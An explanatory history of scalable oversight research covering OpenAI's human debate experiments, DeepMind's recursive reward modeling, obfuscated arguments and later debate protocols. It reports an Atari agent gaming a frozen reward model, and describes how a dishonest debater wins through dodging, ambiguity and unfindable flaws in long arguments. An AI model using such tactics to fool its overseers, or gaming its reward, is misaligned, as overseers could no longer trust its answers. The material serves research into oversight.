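Such experiments are hard to design because the researchers must know the right answer, the judge must not, and the liar needs a plausible wrong answer to defend. OpenAI staff had already tried a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won. But the judge could also expose the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that fast. An AI debater might not, so the honest player may win this game only because people are slow to make up lies.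 Subject experts standing in for AI debaters have a similar weakness, since most have practised only telling the truth about their subject.

An informal debate about theoretical computer science failed in a more useful way. A layperson who was present throughout decided that the liar was honest. She had misunderstood the question near the start, and Irving, who was arguing for the true answer, never corrected her because he didn't know. The organisers let a judge ask questions during the next debate. By 2022 Irving considered this essential. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), he said that having only the two machines talk, as in the 2018 paper, was "just not the right thing to do".

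The essay also proposed testing whether debate reduces known biases. In an earlier study, researchers had answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, and otherwise identical résumés got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Irving and Askell suggested adding a few steps of debate to such a decision. The test would not require knowing which applicants deserved an interview, only that the answer should not depend on the name.

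Irving said in 2019 that nobody on the debate project had experience running experiments on people. OpenAI announced in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) that it would hire social scientists to work on these questions full time. Its researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and they continued to meet the organisers regularly. Irving then hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she had uncovered a problem that still had no good solution.

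## Did DeepMind's recursive reward modeling come from OpenAI?

Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg published DeepMind's proposal on 19 November 2018, a month after OpenAI's amplification paper and six months after its debate paper. Leike, Martic and Legg had also worked with OpenAI on the 2017 preference paper. A reader soon asked publicly whether DeepMind had taken the idea from OpenAI, and replies from both labs suggest that its origin was more mixed.

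Leike and colleagues wanted to create agents that act as their users intend. They started from the reward modeling of 2017, which fails when the user cannot judge the results, and proposed recursive reward modeling to address this. They presented it as a research direction that might not succeed and had not yet tried the recursive part.

### Each agent helps judge the next

The procedure trains a series of agents:

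1. The user trains agent 1 with ordinary reward modeling, on a task whose results she can judge alone.
2. She trains agent 2 on a harder task. Agent 1 helps her judge the results, and a new reward model learns from these assisted judgements.
3. She continues in the same way, so that agent k−1 always helps her judge agent k.

The helper has a different job from the agent it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues' main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels, which the user would have to read in full to give feedback. If she needs seven hours per novel, comparing 900 pairs of novels would take her 12,600 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. Training the simulated robot to do a backflip took about the same number of comparisons.

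Her helpers summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is simpler than writing the novel, because it covers one aspect of the book and produces much less text. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can judge the helpers' work and train them with reward modeling too.

*Scalable agent alignment* (Leike 2019), a set of talk slides, uses a research paper as its example. The user wants to know whether the paper is well written and novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. Helpers report on each point, and she combines their reports into one verdict.

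In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explained how to build a deeper hierarchy. Suppose an agent designs a computer chip so complicated that even an expert cannot follow the plans. The user lists what she cares about, such as the chip's speed and how it handles heat, and plans a helper to assess each. If she could not judge a report on heat either, she splits that job again, until she reaches jobs she can judge unaided. The helpers for those jobs are trained first, then the ones above them. Finally, one reward model learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and helpers, so the tree doesn't have to be consulted every time the agent tries something.

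Recursive reward modeling differs from amplification as OpenAI tested it, where the expert splits up the task itself. A person using that method to write a novel would have to decide how to divide the writing. With recursive reward modeling, she divides only the work of evaluating the novel, and the agent can write it in any way.

Her list of things to judge must be complete, because the agent isn't held to anything she leaves out. An agent writing a novel, for example, might score well with a borrowed plot if none of its helpers checks for originality. Irving had a similar objection to amplification, that people may not think of every subquestion that matters. Leike and colleagues hoped that one agent could propose a list of things to judge and another could point out what was missing. A year later, Leike called training agents to propose the lists "very, very far future stuff". He expected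 human experts to write them by hand, which he thought would be enough for hierarchies three or five levels deep.

### What the scheme assumes

One of the two assumptions Leike and colleagues stated is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They argued that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning models had already learned other concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

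A joint experiment by the two labs partly supports this assumption. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated recordings of a skilled player, then learned from comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program that knew the real score made the comparisons, which let the researchers check what the reward model had learned. The learned reward tracked the score well in some games, including Beamrider and Q\*bert, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye.

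The researchers also trained new agents from scratch on finished reward models that they no longer updated. In three games, the new agents found loopholes. In Hero, a player earns points for shooting spiders. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the agent learned to stand close to a spider, begin to fire and turn away, so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted a hit each time, and the agent repeated the trick endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploits of this kind when the comparisons continued throughout training.

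That is encouraging for ordinary reward modeling. In a task that needs helpers, though, the user would notice a loophole only if the helpers pointed it out.

When people made the comparisons instead of the program, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The annotators were supposed to judge only what happened in the clip, but they tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. As a result, some agents got stuck repeating useless moves. So even a reward model that fits people's judgements perfectly may fail to reward what they intended.

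Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long written about AI alignment, raised a more basic problem in the comments under Vika's announcement of the paper. He argued that people's judgement is reliable only in fairly familiar situations, and that a very capable AI might quickly change the user's surroundings into something unfamiliar. Leike agreed that this was important but said it was outside the paper's scope, which was to align one agent with one user. He considered that task the hardest technical part of the alignment problem.

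Dai doubted that the two could be separated. An agent that faithfully follows its user's preferences would count as aligned by a simple definition. But if those preferences make sense in ordinary life and turn into random guesses in unfamiliar situations, few people would be happy with what the agent does there. Dai suggested that DeepMind describe its goal as an easier problem that might prepare researchers for the full one.

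Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The hierarchy depends on this because each helper's job must be easier than the job of the agent it helps to judge.

Leike and colleagues noted that the assumption fails for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. If an agent answers "no" when asked whether 8,051 is prime, the user can check that only by working out the answer herself. The assumption holds again if she also asks for an explanation. She can check "No, because it is 83 × 97" with one multiplication, whereas finding those factors herself would take much longer.

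### A plan and its largest weakness

To argue that recursion extends what a user can judge, Leike and colleagues borrowed an analogy from the debate paper and credited it to Irving, Christiano and Amodei. It uses two symbols from logic. ∃x means "there is an x", and ∀y means "for every y". Write φ(x) for the user's verdict that behaviour x is acceptable. Ordinary reward modeling then resembles the problem

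∃x φ(x)

The agent searches for an x, such as a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, and the user checks it. Finding such a route can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it. This setup is at the level of NP, where the debate paper had placed RLHF.

With one helper, the problem becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

A commenter on Vika's post didn't see how splitting up a task produced the ∀ ("for every"). The commenter's example was an agent that works out 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 by asking for 1 + 2 and 3 + 4, which involves no "for every" claim. Leike replied that this was an example of a different method. In recursive reward modeling, the agent does the task without splitting it up, and only the evaluation is divided.

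His own example had two agents. One proposes a plan, x, and the other names the plan's largest weakness, y. The user decides whether y is a real weakness and how serious it is, then passes or fails the plan. The planner wins if the plan passes, and the critic wins if it fails. The ∀ comes from the critic's freedom to choose any weakness. If the best possible critic can't find an objection that makes the plan fail, no such objection exists, so the user learns something about every possible objection by considering only one.

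Suppose the plan is to move a hospital's records to a new computer system over a weekend. The user might approve it because the schedule looks sensible. A good critic tells her that the pharmacy cannot look up patients' allergies while the old system is off, and she can judge that objection without understanding the rest of the plan. If the critic complains about the cost of overtime instead, she approves the plan without learning of the allergy problem.

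Christiano called the analogy loose because it assumes a perfect planner and a perfect critic, while a trained agent does not find the best option at each step. Leike and colleagues pointed out that mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating ∃s and ∀s, and that each new level of helpers adds one more. They took this to suggest that the method could cover a very general range of tasks.

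The analogy with debate fits some helpers better than others. Leike acknowledged that the planner and critic resemble two debaters, although the user is more involved than a debate judge, need not give a simple pass or fail, and can look at more than text. The fantasy novelist's helpers don't oppose each other this way. An agent that summarises the plot has no stake in whether the novel fails, so a good summary doesn't show that the book would survive every objection.

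### Do errors accumulate?

Each agent in the series learns from judgements that the previous one helped to make, so a mistake can travel upwards. A simple sum shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose there are five levels, each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The user would then get a fully sound result about 77% of the time. With ten levels the figure falls to 60%. With five levels that are each right 99% of the time, it is 95%.

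Real errors probably aren't independent, and this could make the result better or worse. A mistake low in the hierarchy may do no harm if the user can compare it with several other reports. But agent k trains for a long time against a reward that depends on agent k−1, and may learn to seek out the cases that agent k−1 gets wrong. The agent that fired past the spider did something similar with a single reward model. A helper that is right about 95% of ordinary novels might be right much less often about novels written to score well with it.

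Leike and colleagues left the question open. They suggested using groups of agents instead of single ones, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If an extra check caught half the errors at each of the five levels, the 77% would rise to 88%. They thought that if such measures kept errors within bounds, and if reward modeling produced aligned agents at each step, one could argue by induction that the whole series was aligned, since the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent makes it possible to train another. The argument needs every step to hold, and so far there was good evidence only for simple tasks at the bottom level.

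In December 2019 Leike said that his team had not done much work on accumulating errors and that the recursion itself was still "only in the idea stage". Suitable experiments were hard to find, he said, because the task had to be too difficult for a person to judge alone but easy enough for existing agents to perform. One option was chess with a beginner as the judge. Helpers would colour the squares under threat, and the beginner would use the colours to decide whether a position was checkmate. Leike thought this could show how well an agent learns when the judge sometimes makes mistakes, but that simpler experiments could show this too.

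He also doubted that the method suited moral philosophy. People could train an agent to write a book on the subject and judge whether the book was novel and interesting, but it was unclear how they would check that it had changed the reader's values in the right direction. The method needs some judgement at the lowest level that people can make with confidence, because the higher levels build on it.

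### Was it part of Christiano's agenda?

Dai also asked whether DeepMind's agenda was a subset of Christiano's. Christiano had already written a post about applying reward modeling recursively, and Dai wondered whether the DeepMind team had read it. If the agenda was a subset, Dai would be glad that more people were working on Christiano's ideas, but disappointed that DeepMind was not offering a separate approach that might succeed if those ideas failed.

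Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure." While developing recursive reward modeling, his team had understood amplification as something quite different, namely training a model to copy the steps of an expert's reasoning. After consulting Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, they called this "imitating expert reasoning" in the paper and treated it as an alternative to their own method. They illustrated it with the question about pineapples in Denmark. They thought this approach might produce agents that were easier to understand and trust, but might not be competitive on cost and performance.

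By the time of the exchange, Leike understood amplification much more broadly. He listed debate, Ought's factored cognition, AlphaGo and recursive reward modeling as examples, and added that it was not obvious to him what wouldn't count.

Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling did fit his two-step framework of amplification and distillation, but that he understood DeepMind had reached it "mostly independently". He had meant iterated amplification as a tool for analysis, not a claim to own every method with that structure, and he hoped he had not made it harder for others to get credit. He did not think debate had this structure, although he and Irving expected either both methods to work or neither.

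Christiano's reply is useful evidence because he had the most to gain from saying that DeepMind had borrowed his idea. But it is second-hand, since he was describing how other people arrived at their idea. Leike's account is first-hand, but he had an interest in the agenda being new. The two accounts agree, and neither rules out some influence.

Christiano clearly came first in the written record. In his 2014 version of amplification, Hugh consulted Arthur while rating Arthur's actions, which is closer to recursive reward modeling than to the question-answering of the 2018 paper. In March 2017 he described a loop in which a person has an hour to think and can call on the current agent thousands of times, and her judgements then define the reward for training the next agent. The amplification paper of October 2018 also mentioned learning a reward function from the combined team as future work.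 Leike and colleagues acknowledged the connection and described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning.

His being first does not show that DeepMind copied him. Leike's team could have reached the idea through its own work. Once a reward model can train an agent on any task a person can judge, an obvious next step is to train agents to help people judge. The team also had a different goal. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI and Ought mostly discussed systems that answer questions, whereas he wanted to train agents that act in the world, for instance with a mouse and keyboard. His doctorate was on the theory of such agents.

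People at OpenAI influenced the finished paper. Its acknowledgements thank Christiano, Irving, Amodei, Stuhlmüller and Elizabeth Barnes, among many others, for detailed feedback. Irving and Amodei also co-wrote the Atari paper, which came out four days earlier, so the two labs were in close contact that autumn. Leike said that Christiano's comments had been very helpful. The complexity analogy came from OpenAI, and the comparison with imitating expert reasoning developed partly through conversation with Christiano.

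The thanks to Barnes are weaker evidence of a link to OpenAI. She later ran OpenAI's debate experiments, but Irving hired her only after the agenda was published. According to *Beth Barnes*, a profile on the website of METR, the AI evaluation organisation she founded, she also worked with DeepMind's chief scientist. The profile gives no dates, so she may have been helping as a DeepMind colleague in November 2018.

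Leike's team most likely came up with the recursive step on its own, after Christiano had published a version of it, and then worked out with OpenAI's researchers how the two were related. Only early drafts or messages from 2018 could show how independent that work was. Other researchers continued to treat recursive reward modeling as a separate proposal. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) listed it with iterated amplification and debate as one of the major contenders. After Leike moved to OpenAI, the method became the basis of the company's main direction in alignment research, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*.

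## What went wrong when OpenAI tested debate with people, and has it been fixed?

Beth Barnes began running debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, working with Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Long Ouyang. They kept finding ways for a liar to win, and changed the rules each time. They could not stop one tactic, in which a debater defends a false answer with an argument so long that neither side can find the mistake. Researchers have since proved that debate can withstand this tactic under certain conditions, but nobody has a general solution.

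### Physics questions for lay judges

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues followed Irving and Askell's proposal and tested debate with people in place of models. To explain why, they wrote in *Writeup* that a physicist paid according to how good her answers looked to a layperson would have a reason to give lazy and wrong answers that sounded convincing.

OpenAI's team took its questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same amount. Two people who understood the physics debated each question. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one by any means the rules allowed. The judge did not know the answer and had at most 10 minutes to read the debate and choose. The team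 aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

At first the debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to hire many judges through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Those workers tended to rush, but careless judging was not the only problem. The debates also failed with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on the task and could question the debaters.

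The team then stopped collecting large numbers of verdicts and worked in a quick cycle. They ran debates, looked for a dishonest tactic that won, changed the rules to defeat it and started again.

### One rule for each tactic

The liar's simplest tactic was to avoid the question. In one debate about ice, the honest player asked whether the answer would change if the ice's density varied. The liar pretended not to know what "varying" meant and replied with another question. A judge who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell whether the liar is dodging or fairly asking for clarification.

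*Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020, lists the tactics they found and the rules they introduced to counter them. The table gives the main ones.

| What the liar does | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Dodges questions and steers away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
| Makes true claims that are misleading together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
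| Changes what an ambiguous phrase means | The opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returns to the same question endlessly | A debater pays a few points to choose the next claim |
| Overstates how certain a claim is | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Making debaters give up points to steer the debate works because they know more than the judge. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times to steer towards it, then win them back by exposing it. A liar facing an honest argument has no mistake to find, so they only lose points.

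The last rule in the table fixes a less obvious problem. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge picks the debater whose estimate was closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time.

### Cross-examination

Narrowing the debate to one claim made ambiguity more dangerous, because the judge saw each claim with little context. In one debate the liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub would overflow only if the total displacement increased, which it doesn't. The liar used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

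Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that had not seen the rest of the debate. The resulting rule is called cross-examination:

1. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement.
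2. Later, the opponent asks the saved copy what the statement meant. In this case, does "the iceberg" include the air?
3. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent plans to attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning.
4. If the copy answers consistently, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that this meaning makes false. If it doesn't, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

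A language model can easily be reset to an earlier point in a debate and questioned there, but a person can't, so the human debaters had to go back and replay a debate when an answer surprised the other side. The team also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question.

In theory, cross-examination also expanded the class of problems debate can solve with perfect debaters from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to read.

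### An argument with a mistake nobody can find

The NEXP result, like the one for PSPACE, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A question about water squirting from two pipes, which Barnes debated by playing both sides, showed how this assumption could cause trouble. She was fairly sure that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one jet would go farther. She believed this second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

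Barnes and Christiano later called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake. An example from logic shows that a dishonest debater can make such an argument without understanding the subject better than the opponent.

Let F be the false answer. The liar picks a statement A that neither side can settle, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but finding out which would mean settling A. The liar can split each claim the same way. Each round doubles the number of claims and still leaves only one false, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims.

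If an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and one is wrong, an honest debater who picks a step at random for the judge to check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the judge sees a true step and the liar wins. A model trained this way would almost never receive a reward for honesty.

The judge could instead reject any long argument that she hasn't checked completely. But then an honest debater with 1,000 true steps would lose to an opponent who says there is probably a mistake somewhere. Nearly every step in the false argument is also true, so the judge can't tell the two arguments apart by checking one random step in a single debate. She could check all 1,000 steps, but then she wouldn't need the debate.

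Barnes and Christiano concluded that they could trust an argument only if it was short enough for a random search to find a mistake, or robust enough to survive unless many steps were false. For example, if a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are false, checking 22 random steps of a failed argument gives about a 90% chance of finding a false one.

The team thought many important decisions would fit neither description. An expert may be right because of intuition from hundreds of problems, and an argument for the same answer that a layperson can check may need a great many steps. The team wrote out less than half of the tree of claims for each of two honest arguments from the physics debates, and each already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

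Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The new finding was that people could create it in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question the team was studying. But the evidence was informal. Barnes told Filan that they had constructed a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", and had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. They also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Such arguments provably exist, but how often a trained model would find and use them is unknown.

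If the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can make random checks. The 2018 paper had placed RLHF at the level of NP, so most of debate's theoretical advantage over RLHF disappears.

### Why amplification and recursive reward modeling have the same problem

In iterated amplification, the model may give plausible but wrong answers to subquestions that are too hard for it. A reply in the discussion under *Debate update* explained that people can't always tell a tree of subquestions and answers with such mistakes from a good one without unpacking the whole tree, so distillation can pass the mistakes on.

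In recursive reward modeling, a helper reviewing a plan to move a bank to new software might estimate that the plan will probably fail without being able to identify which of its 1,000 steps is at fault. If the user approves every plan in which the helper can't identify a specific flaw, the planner learns to write plans whose flaws are hard to identify, but she will reject some good plans if she turns down every one the helper rates as likely to fail.

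### Writing out the whole argument

The doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed at DeepMind in 2023 deals with arguments short enough for a model to write out. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob goes through it and names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

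In the 1,000-step example, Bob checks all 1,000 steps and finds the mistake. This takes machine time, but the judge still looks at only one step. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the limits on both the debaters, who do a polynomial amount of work, and the judge, who does far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

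People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version assumes that small shifts in people's answers have only a limited effect on the conclusion, measured by a number K. If K is 2 and no answer's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability shifts by less than two points. The number of human judgements grows with K², so for an argument of a million steps the method saves work only if K is well below 1,000.

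Even a constant number of judgements can be large. With K equal to 1, the paper's protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers about the disputed step. The proof leaves wide safety margins, so a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

The harder limitation is that Alice must write out her whole argument. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain every line in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. In ordinary debate, the debaters skip this and go straight to the disputed point. The method also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The 2023 paper left open whether any method could handle arguments too long to write out while still giving the honest side an efficient way to win.

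### Estimating where the mistake might be

Two years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to do this. Irving was then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras were at Google DeepMind. In their version, Bob no longer has to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
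2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, in proportion to its size, and loses points if she is wrong. To see why this helps, ignore the intermediate rounds and return to the 1,000 steps with one hidden mistake. Bob says that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she picks a step at random and says that 99.9% is too low. She has a 0.999 chance of gaining 0.001 points and a 0.001 chance of losing 0.999:

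0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

On average she gains nothing, and she does no better by saying "too high." She can gain only if she knows more about the mistake than Bob's probabilities reflect.

The same arithmetic causes trouble when Alice is honest. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and Bob falsely insists that exactly one is wrong. He again gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, so Alice gains only 0.001 points whichever step she picks, and Bob is barely penalized for lying about the whole conclusion.

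Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true argument to be stable, which they measure with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. Their example of a stable claim is that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps, laid out in a single round, has a ρ of 1,000.

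The main theorem has two parts:

- **An honest Alice can win.** If she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can guarantee herself a minimum average score, whatever Bob does.
- **A dishonest Alice can't profit much.** For any strategy she uses, Bob has one that holds down her average score and needs only a limited number of calls to models like her. This holds even if her argument is unstable.

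The method may therefore reject a true argument that depends on every detail, such as a long mathematical proof, but it gives Alice no reason to use such an argument to support a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts separately. Part of the original problem remains, because Barnes and Christiano wanted to accept long true arguments as well as reject long false ones.

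The amount of computation required is another obstacle. With ten subclaims per round, three rounds and ρ equal to 4, training needs on the order of 64 (4³) debates to produce a useful signal, compared with 1,000 (10³) when Bob picks subclaims at random. This saving requires the number of subclaims to be much larger than ρ. But the theorem's limit on Bob's work includes a factor that multiplies by eight with each added subclaim, reaching 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

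The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs one by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Experiments are needed to test whether training would find such a strategy.

The original version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.

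### Doing without the second debater

Also in July 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi published another response from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How to Avoid Debate*. They objected that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They replaced the pair with a single model that has to prove its answer to a much weaker checker.

Cryptographers have long known how to do this for exactly defined calculations. Their methods generally fail when the calculation relies on something nobody can write as a formula, such as human judgement, which is why debate theorists had turned to two competing models. Other researchers had already proved that no single-model method can cover every calculation of this kind, so Chen and colleagues looked for special cases.

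In one case, the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers change, so the checker can test a random sample. If the result tolerates errors in 10% of the answers, the sample needed is about the same size for 1,000 answers as for a million. In the other case, the source of the answers has a simple algebraic structure, and the checker needs to consult it only once. Chen and colleagues give a database as an example.

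They suggest making human judgement more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority view. This helps against careless raters, but it doesn't protect an argument that depends on every step in a long chain. If 100 people judge each of 1,000 steps, changing 51 of the 100,000 answers can still reverse the verdict on one step and therefore the conclusion. The method works for arguments in which one hidden mistake doesn't matter, a case Barnes and Christiano had already identified as one they could trust.

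### Did researchers lose interest?

A commenter under *Debate update* asked whether the problem explained an apparent fall in research on amplification. In 2023 a forum commenter extended the suggestion to debate, saying that interest in both methods seemed to have fallen outside OpenAI. Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, replied that he didn't understand why the finding had changed so many people's minds. He had never seen good reason to think that the three methods would scale indefinitely, and he did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle to tasks such as alignment research for a while. He added that many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about debate and were running experiments, but rarely posted about them on forums.

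Christiano thought the problem was a large part of the obstacle to scaling debate or amplification indefinitely, but he doubted that it greatly influenced what most researchers chose to work on.

Later publications support Leike's account. In November 2023, DeepMind released its doubly-efficient debate paper and Anthropic published a progress report on debate. DeepMind later ran experiments with models as debaters. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described debate between AIs with a human moderator as the main agenda in that line of work, and credited a collaborator at Anthropic. Theoretical work also continued, with papers such as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

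The claim is more plausible for 2021 and 2022, but people were also changing jobs then. Irving had gone to DeepMind, and by April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate and Christiano was starting his own research organisation. The finding did influence what Christiano worked on next. He and Barnes had begun studying when people can trust what a model has learned from data without checking it through an argument.

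Irving, who co-wrote both the doubly-efficient and prover-estimator papers, told Reed in August 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." By then he was chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution. He thought there was "a pretty good shot" that any form of scalable oversight would run into the problem once models became too capable for people to supervise reliably. In his view, current experiments can't settle the matter because today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours.

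## What did DeepMind do with debate after Geoffrey Irving arrived?

Geoffrey Irving brought debate from OpenAI to DeepMind, but his team there first worked on abilities that models would need for a useful debate. It trained one model to quote its sources and another to follow written rules in conversation. DeepMind published its broad test of models debating each other in July 2024, three months after Irving started working for the British government. His former colleagues continued the work, and debate became the main focus of the oversight research in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan. The same plan covers recursive reward modeling, DeepMind's own proposal, in a few sentences.

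Irving joined OpenAI in 2017. He spent two years there, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, so he probably moved to DeepMind in 2019. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

### "Make AI critique itself"

DeepMind explained the team's purpose in a hiring post in the spring of 2022. A separate Alignment Team ran many small projects to generate ideas. Irving's team took the most promising ideas and tried to make them work on the strongest models available. The post summed up its approach as "make AI critique itself" and set out three lines of work:

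- **Help people supervise.** Agents should explain what they do, cite evidence and argue against themselves when they are wrong.
- **Make explanations honest.** An agent's explanation should match the reasoning that actually produced its behaviour.
- **Look for rare failures.** Researchers should deliberately provoke misbehaviour that does not appear in normal use, a practice known as red-teaming.

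The team thought none of these would be enough alone. An agent that only has to explain itself can decide first and invent a justification afterwards. An agent that reveals all its reasoning might produce terabytes of it, which nobody could read. Red-teamers need a reliable way to judge behaviour before they can say they have found a failure.

Debate was the post's example of how to help people supervise. According to the post, researchers had to design the tree of possible debates so that it contains every relevant consideration, and train the agents so that the one path they take reflects the whole tree. The team thought the lasting idea was that "agents should critique themselves", which many sets of rules could achieve, and did not expect to end up with the 2018 game. A good set of rules would leave room for other tools, such as methods for inspecting a model's internal reasoning. The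 team also advertised for cognitive scientists to run experiments on people, with no machine learning experience required, much as Irving and Amanda Askell had urged in 2019.

DeepMind described the team's recent safety papers as steps in this direction and said it would "continue to build out towards debate and generalizations".

### GopherCite learns to quote

A debater who makes a factual claim has to give the judge some way to check it. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, worked on that part of the problem, with Irving among the authors. Their system, GopherCite, answers a question in three steps:

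1. It sends the question to Google Search and collects the top results.
2. Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, writes several answers. Each comes with a passage from one of the documents, and a constraint on the output guarantees that the passage is word for word.
3. A reward model scores the answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

The researchers first showed Gopher a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Contractors picked out the good ones, leaving a training set of about 5,000. Raters then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on about 33,000 of these comparisons. The raters also marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true.

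On 115 short factual questions, raters found GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had selected from Wikipedia. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the figure was 67%. The system could decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. When it skipped about 30% of the questions, its success rate on the rest rose above 90% for the short questions and above 80% for the explanations.

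The results were much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to draw out false answers that models pick up from human writing. GopherCite's training made it no more truthful there. A quotation shows only that somebody wrote something, and the document might be fiction or wrong. The raters and the reward model also had only the passage and the document's title to judge by. Suppose GopherCite answers that a drug has no side effects and quotes a sentence about a trial in which no patient fell ill. If the document mentions in the next sentence that the trial had six patients, the rater won't see it.

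Menick and colleagues named debate as one possible way to reward models for quotations that do not mislead, though they did not give GopherCite an opponent. In a debate, an opponent who had read the same article could expose a misleading quotation by quoting the sentence that follows it.

### Sparrow learns to follow rules

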